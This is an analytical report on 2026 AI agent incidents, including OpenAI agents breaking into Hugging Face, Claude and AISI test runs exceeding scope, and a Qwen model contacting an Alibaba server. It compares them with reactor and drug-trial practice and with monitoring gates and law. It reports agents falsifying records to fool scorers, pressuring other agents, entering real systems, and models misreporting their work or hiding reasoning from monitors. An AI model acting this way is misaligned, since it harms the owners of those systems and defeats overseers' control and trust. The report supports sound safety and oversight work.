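Nobody has established why the model did this. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Cohere considered two explanations, harmless remnants of the model's training and a deliberate mechanism for contacting its maker. Cohere said that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could tell which was right. Outside researchers favoured the harmless explanation. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, they reasoned that if Alibaba had trained the model on thousands of practice exercises that routinely stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model would have learned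 to save files there by default.

In a follow-up test to find out what had set off the request, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it write the rest. The model sometimes filled in an Alibaba address. Critics said that this steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred unprompted. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such help. It then published the raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that a sceptic who examined this material accepted that the model invents suspicious addresses, but found no proof of a secret channel or of an intention to hide anything.

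When a boxed test goes wrong, it should go roughly like this. Something unexpected happened, no outsider had to deal with the consequences, and Cohere had intact records that other people could argue about. The sandbox could block the request without any check on whether it was suspicious or what the model intended. But blocking it also cut the observation short. Cohere saw the model try to send a test string, but could not see whether it would have sent anything more valuable if that first upload had worked. A decoy server inside the sandbox might have shown that without letting anything out.

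### What the models were trying to do

Four of the five subgoals that Babcock and colleagues listed in 2016 closely match what the agents at Hugging Face did. The agents worked toward a passing score, tried to tamper with the scorer and the records, searched for weaknesses, and acted on the outside world to get what they needed.

The fifth, a wish for systems like themselves to survive, is harder to find. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that took part in experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help other agents. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. This is compatible with part of the 2016 reasoning, that a system would value others that shared its goals, but it is very different from an AI resisting being switched off. No Claude model copied itself out of the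 test environment in the cases that Anthropic reported in July.

The 2016 list also treated passing a test as a means to some further goal, but at Hugging Face passing seems to have been the goal itself. At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% of the records had small falsifications. Every agent that explained itself said it wanted to fool the automatic scorer, and none said it wanted to fool people. The agents resemble the Mario player of the 2016 paper, which leaves its game because there are more points outside, though unlike that player, many of them understood that they were somewhere they should not be.

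In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the actions that AISI reported "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted. The comparison fits AISI's case, where nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. It fits OpenAI's contest entry less well, because that model did the opposite of an explicit instruction.

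Cohere's case doesn't fit the list. The request looks more like a habit than the pursuit of a goal, because it leads nowhere, serves no visible purpose and contradicts the model's stated plan.

### Faults in the tests, or evidence about the models

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The testers told Claude to attack as part of a hacking exercise. Their prompt set no limits on where Claude could look and stated that nothing real was within reach. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't show that the test has ended. Given what the models had been led to believe, most of what they did was what the testers had asked for. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly specified which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the problem, and that the safeguards on its public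 models would have blocked it.

The other organisations can point to similar faults in their tests. In some of AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the exercise's intended scope. OpenAI's tests included many tasks that its models could not solve, and gave agents no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. In AISI's later simulation with Astra, an explicit ban on using the internet cut the attacks about thirtyfold, which also supports this side of the argument. If small changes to a test remove most of the behaviour, calling it a fixed trait of the model seems misleading.

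One reason to treat these events as evidence about the models is that behavior differed even when the test stayed the same. A fault in the test creates an opportunity to cross the boundary, but it cannot explain why only some models take it. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went out of bounds far more often than Sol. In OpenAI's contest, earlier models faced the same sandbox and gave up. At Hugging Face, at least one agent read what the others were doing and declined to join them.

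Misunderstanding also does not explain what some of the agents did. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system. AISI found that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. Nobody had told its Mythos 5 agent to deceive anyone. OpenAI accepts much of this argument. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

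The two explanations are compatible, because harm requires both an opening and a model that uses it. Let a be the share of runs in which the model can get out, and b the share of those runs in which it then does something unauthorised. The overall rate is ab. Anthropic found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but we can infer little about b from this. The 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say in how many it had a live connection and any reason to use it. If the number was 60, b was 10%, but if it was 6,000, b was only 0.1%. At AISI every run had access, so a was 1, and the 8% overall rate is a direct estimate of b for that exercise and mix of models.

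Repairing a test lowers a, while training a model to stay within its limits lowers b. This separation holds as long as a depends only on the testers. At Hugging Face, a also depended on the agents, who made the opening themselves by persistently looking for weaknesses. A disposition to keep looking then raises both a and b, and testers cannot dismiss the result as a mistake in the set-up. This makes the OpenAI incident the group's strongest evidence about models. Anthropic's evidence is much weaker, apart from the four runs with Opus 4.7.

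Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because its newest model was the one that stopped. It correctly adds that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The three models faced different exercises and had different evidence that their targets were real. AISI found that Mythos 5 misbehaved more often than the other models, which is a reason not to expect steady improvement from one model to the next.

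The evidence suggests that the agents tend to pursue an assigned result very hard and give too little weight to anyone in the way. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, perhaps the last one. A reader suggested a simpler interpretation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator. That reading may well be right, but it is not especially reassuring, because the people whose servers the agents entered were no better off if the motive was a high score rather than power.

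In its prospectus, Anthropic puts less of the blame on test set-up than it did in its July post. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus calls actions that run counter to a user's intent "misaligned behavior" and gives access to third-party systems as an example. This is a general warning about future models, not a judgment on the incidents, and companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that the prospectus treats alignment problems mostly as prosaic and plays down the danger.

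### What case reports leave out

It is tempting to line up these incidents and ask which model is the most dangerous, but the organisations counted different things.

| Case | Reported | Out of | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | A few examples | Not given | How much staff used the model |
| Hugging Face | About 700 agents | Tens of thousands launched | How many had the chance to join |
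| Anthropic, July post | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | How many had a live connection and a reason to use it |
| AISI | 10 runs | 122 runs | How far agents influenced later runs |
| Cohere | Fewer than 1 action | 100,000 actions | How often the behaviour occurs in other kinds of work |

Cohere's figure is far below AISI's 8%, but it counts single actions, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in one run. At 200 actions per run, one in 100,000 actions would mean about one run in 500. The figure for Hugging Face depends even more on the denominator. About 700 agents out of tens of thousands is a few per cent at most, but more than 90% of those active on the board during the main attack took part.

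Organisations can report only what they notice, and may not report all of that. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and other developers may have similar evidence in records that nobody has searched. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders must rely on Anthropic's description of what the models were thinking.

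Early accounts can be badly wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that one or two agents were previously believed to have carried out the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* follows the changes OpenAI made to its description of the incident before the full report, such as adding that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach does not regard dated corrections as a failure of public reporting, though silently changing the claims would have been one.

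The companies involved have different commercial interests. Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells its own models to governments, and those governments may become warier of free Chinese models. A developer whose model has broken into another company has an interest in blaming the test, since a faulty test is easier to fix than a faulty model. OpenAI's acceptance that alignment had failed is more credible because it went against that interest.

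The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best outside check on any of these cases, but its terms were narrow. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them, but it could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They did not check OpenAI's own report. A commenter on LessWrong thought these terms far too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

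METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions investigators should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

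## How first use is staged in reactors, drug trials and AI laboratories

After the incidents of summer 2026, AI companies added more formal steps between training a model and using it. Other fields have long had to try things for the first time, with very different results. Physicists in Chicago in 1942 could measure how close they were to a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before they reached it. Researchers in London in 2006 gave six people a drug that had done well in animals, and all six nearly died.

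### Chicago Pile-1

Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, was a stack of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium inside. A team under the physicist Enrico Fermi built it in October and November 1942 and started it on 2 December. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

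Some neutrons escape through the surface of the pile, and a small pile loses a larger share of them than a large one. Materials that would give a k above 1 in an infinitely large pile may therefore give an effective k below 1 in a real one. The team had to find out how good its materials were and how large the pile could grow before its effective k reached 1, which is called the critical size.

To test the materials, the team built smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction, and put a neutron source near the bottom of each. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes three of them, each about 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high. The number of neutrons in such a pile falls exponentially with height, by a factor of about 2.7 every b centimetres. The more neutrons fission adds, the more slowly the number falls. For a pile of effective width a,

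k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²),

where L measures how far neutrons typically travel before something absorbs them. In one test pile, a was 256.9 cm, b was 62.74 cm and L² was 712 cm², so k was about 1.032 for those materials. If b had been 57.8 cm, k would have been exactly 1. Purer graphite raised k to 1.039, and uranium metal in place of uranium oxide raised it to about 1.07.

The team then measured the real pile as it grew. Uranium emits a few neutrons without any outside help. If each of these has k successors on average, k² in the generation after that, and so on, the total is

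1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k), as long as k is below 1.

The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. It grows without limit as k approaches 1, which makes it awkward to extrapolate. Its reciprocal falls to zero, which is easy to follow on a graph.

Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius, R², by this activity, A. The result fell steadily as the pile grew and reached zero at about the 56th layer. It would have stayed constant if the materials had had a k of exactly 1. The last column below gives a forecast of the critical layer, made by extending a straight line through each row and the one above it.

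| Layers built | Foil activity (A) | R²/A | Forecast critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The early forecasts are too low because the curve flattens as it approaches zero. This error is on the safe side, since a team that trusted the forecasts would have taken precautions several layers too soon. Well before the critical layer, Fermi's team put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile, and removed them once a day to take a measurement. Any one strip was enough to keep the pile below the critical point.

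Measurements from the small test piles, by contrast, erred in the dangerous direction. Fermi concluded that they had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. They implied that the pile would reach the critical point at an effective radius of about 367 cm, but it did so at 355 cm, roughly three layers earlier. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, also notes that the pile worked when only partly complete. A team relying on the test piles alone might have passed the critical point while still expecting about another day of building. Fermi's team noticed the discrepancy because it was also measuring the pile itself.

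On 2 December the team removed all but one of the strips, then withdrew the last one in stages. While k is below 1, the neutron count rises after each stage and then levels off. After the final stage, the count kept rising. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that Fermi was so sure this would happen that he sent everyone to lunch beforehand.

With all the cadmium out, the effective k was only about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled about once a minute. It rose this slowly because a small percentage of the neutrons appear some time after the fission that produces them. The reaction was also easy to stop, because magnets held two safety rods outside the pile and released them automatically if the neutron count passed a set limit. According to Fermi's report, this mechanism ended the first run, but in Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, Fermi orders a rod back in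 after 28 minutes. By then the pile had reached about half a watt. Ten days later the team ran it at about 200 watts, and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

The project relied little on containment. The pile stood in a rackets court in the middle of the university campus. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project chose the site after Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely, even though the scientists could not be certain they could control the reaction. They had good reason for confidence because they knew which quantity mattered, at what value the pile's behaviour would change, and how far the pile was from that value.

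### TGN1412

The company TeGenero designed the antibody TGN1412 to adjust the immune system gently. Its first trial in people began on 13 March 2006, according to a Royal Statistical Society report (RSS, 2007). Six healthy volunteers received the drug within minutes of one another at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. All six suffered multi-organ failure, as Day (2006) reports in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. They survived, but doctors had to amputate fingers and toes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006).

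The drug had passed the standard tests before it reached people, and the animal results had suggested a wide safety margin. The British government set up an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that the group found no evidence of any cause except the drug's intended action. The antibody acted on its target and set off a cytokine storm, a runaway release of the molecules immune cells use to signal to one another. The group also considered drugs that act specifically on one species inherently hazardous, because their effects are weaker in other animals.

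This undermines the usual way of choosing a first dose, which is to divide the highest dose that doesn't harm animals by a safety factor. Suppose animals tolerate 1,000 units of a drug and the researchers divide by 100. The resulting dose of 10 units should still be harmless if people are up to 100 times as sensitive as the animals. But if the drug hardly acts on those animals at all, they might tolerate 10,000 units, and the same rule would then allow a dose of 100 units for people. The rule therefore permits a higher dose when the animals respond to the drug less than people do. A larger safety factor only partly helps, because the dose these animals tolerate has little to do with human sensitivity.

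Duff's group made 22 recommendations, and its final report favoured a conservative approach to dosing, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006). For higher-risk drugs, researchers now often start at or below the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, called the minimum anticipated biological effect level. They estimate this dose using human cells and other evidence. Animal results can then lower the first dose but can no longer justify a high one by themselves.

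Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports that the group also wanted researchers in trials like this one to give the first dose to a single person and then wait long enough for a reaction to develop. If a reaction takes an hour to appear, six people will have had the drug before the first falls ill when doses are ten minutes apart, but only one when they are two hours apart. Spacing works well against common harms. All six volunteers reacted to TGN1412, so almost anyone who went first would have given the warning. But if a drug seriously harms one person in a hundred, the first volunteer will show no serious harm 99% of the time.

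An AI developer can easily follow this rule by starting one copy of a new model and watching it before starting a thousand. As in drug trials, this could miss rare behaviour, and it could not show what the copies would do together. The lesson about the first dose may matter more. If developers give a model more access when it does well in tests, they will also give more access to a model whose bad behaviour the tests failed to provoke.

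### Gates and pauses at AI companies

AI companies have begun to justify each new stage with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for much longer, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it, and says they can inform decisions about internal use. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases and thinks a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, a safety case would put an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying the system causes a catastrophe, but nobody seems to have a method that could support such a limit for a leading model.

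OpenAI began restricting its training before it had completed any safety case. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it had also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided for each type of work whether it could safely resume. Many runs with Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

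OpenAI also described how it would monitor the runs that continued. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing something suspicious. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after something suspicious is noticed, even when everyone follows the procedure.

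A fast agent can do a lot in an hour. At Hugging Face, one agent gave another a deadline of six minutes. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay now comes from deciding to give the order. No one had to make that decision for the safety rods in Fermi's pile, because the team had fixed the limit in advance. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines move toward that approach. According to The Indian Express, they recommend a system that alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the run before it does harm.

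Those guidelines call safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they describe what OpenAI is working towards more than what it already has. Some of the individual steps are quite specific. Developers should:

- keep automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to write reasoning that pleases the grader
- attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints from the current training run, after a safety analysis
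- store transcripts where nobody can alter them, for example in accounts that allow data to be written only once
- track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which work has to stop

The last of these is the most useful for a boxed test, because it treats recognition as a fault in the measuring instrument.

Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI reviews the safety of both the model and its safeguards. Its November 2026 policy describes checks on how well the model's behaviour matches what its makers intend, and on how easily monitors can detect mistakes or misconduct from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the research environment or contact agents that are meant to be isolated from them. This should find many holes, but it is a weaker check on a new model that is considerably better at finding them than the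 models doing the testing.

OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The decision on whether a model may advance is therefore made by people who work for or oversee the company that wants to use it.

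The gates have stopped work in practice. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training reached an outside chatbot in September. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the delay was meant to strengthen security. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can improve security without having had a breach.

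### GPT-6.1 Astra and the models kept inside

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was to succeed GPT-6 Astra after only a few weeks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot.

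This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can catch a bad model and that the company will act on the result. The failures were frequent enough to show up in a comparison with an earlier version. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that was dangerous but pleasant to use. Customers dislike an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold this one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users.

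OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which makes sense if the faults arose in the later training. So the company is not treating the base model as the problem, and the next version will need the same tests.

A company that decides not to release a model may still use it internally. On 24 November, the news site Axios reported concerns among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI about unreleased models, citing more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers, or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources described tests in which the models were difficult, and at times impossible, to control.

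Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that its sources disagreed about the remedy. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases.

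The unnamed sources cannot show how often models behaved this way, and nobody outside the companies can check the tests they describe. But there were many sources, and the companies don't dispute the central claim in their published replies. If the claim is correct, it weakens every gate that depends on reading a model's reasoning, including the review before internal use. It also weakens the case for internal-only models as a safe compromise, because employees may give such a model access to code and infrastructure that the public could not.

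### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the people or systems overseeing it. Developers must review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. They do not need the state's permission to start that use, but they must send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

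The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the full evaluation and the report to the EU's AI Office are due before the model goes on the European market, so the deadline may never arrive for a model that stays inside the company.

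OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both sets of requirements. It applies to released models and, "in some cases", to the risk that internal models will circumvent oversight. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in was far below both thresholds, so a developer could manage every risk of that size and still allow many smaller accidents.

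The framework requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This resembles the limit fixed in advance that made the safety rods useful. OpenAI also treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on those capabilities. But its risk tiers for loss of control remain exploratory, apart from those for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the second tier when it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, so the developer may have trouble establishing that a model has reached it.

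Drug trials have a stricter check, since a regulator has to authorise the first dose in people. However, British regulators had authorised the TGN1412 trial. Outside approval adds a second opinion, but a regulator who relies on the same misleading animal tests as the developer may well reach the same conclusion. One of Duff's remedies was to give regulators access to independent expertise.

### Looking for an equivalent of k

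In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed AI's nearest equivalent to a reactor's k. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word fragment in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct fragment rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

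Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have made specified improvements in monitoring and understanding models. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits of this kind, with the first to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). An agreed limit would let a cautious company wait without losing ground to its competitors. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

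Physicists knew before they built the pile how its behaviour would change when k passed 1, but nobody knew in advance what a model would be able to do at a log-perplexity of 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, and says he does not know what they will be. Fermi could also extrapolate his measurements to zero, whereas developers do not know the lowest score their data allow. As models approach that limit, smaller reductions in the score should correspond to larger gains in ability.

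Perplexity also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason. Under a limit based on perplexity alone, the two would have counted as about equally dangerous. Even a perfect measure of capability would not show what a model tends to do. In a reactor, k comes close to measuring both capability and tendency, because a pile has no behaviour beyond what its neutrons do.

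Some of the reactor team's methods still transfer well. An AI developer can increase a model's access in small steps, as Fermi increased power, and set the stopping point for each step beforehand. It can keep an automatic shut-off outside the model's reach and continue measuring the real system after small experiments have predicted how it will behave. But stopping a model is less complete than stopping the pile. Pushing in the cadmium ended the chain reaction, while switching off an agent does not remove a harmful software package it has already published, just as stopping a drip does not remove a drug already in the blood.

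A reactor also does not behave differently because someone is testing it. An indium foil used for measurement absorbs a few neutrons, but physicists can calculate the effect. Animals in drug tests do not hide their reactions either, and their results mislead only because animals differ from people. An AI test can likewise mislead because its conditions differ from real use, but it can also mislead because the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour.

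Fermi's measurements became easier to read as the danger approached, because the neutron count rose from 42 at the 15th layer to 12,400 at the 54th. Pachocki, by contrast, expects that as AI models improve, the main methods of checking their alignment will deteriorate further and the models will more often recognise that they are being tested or trained.
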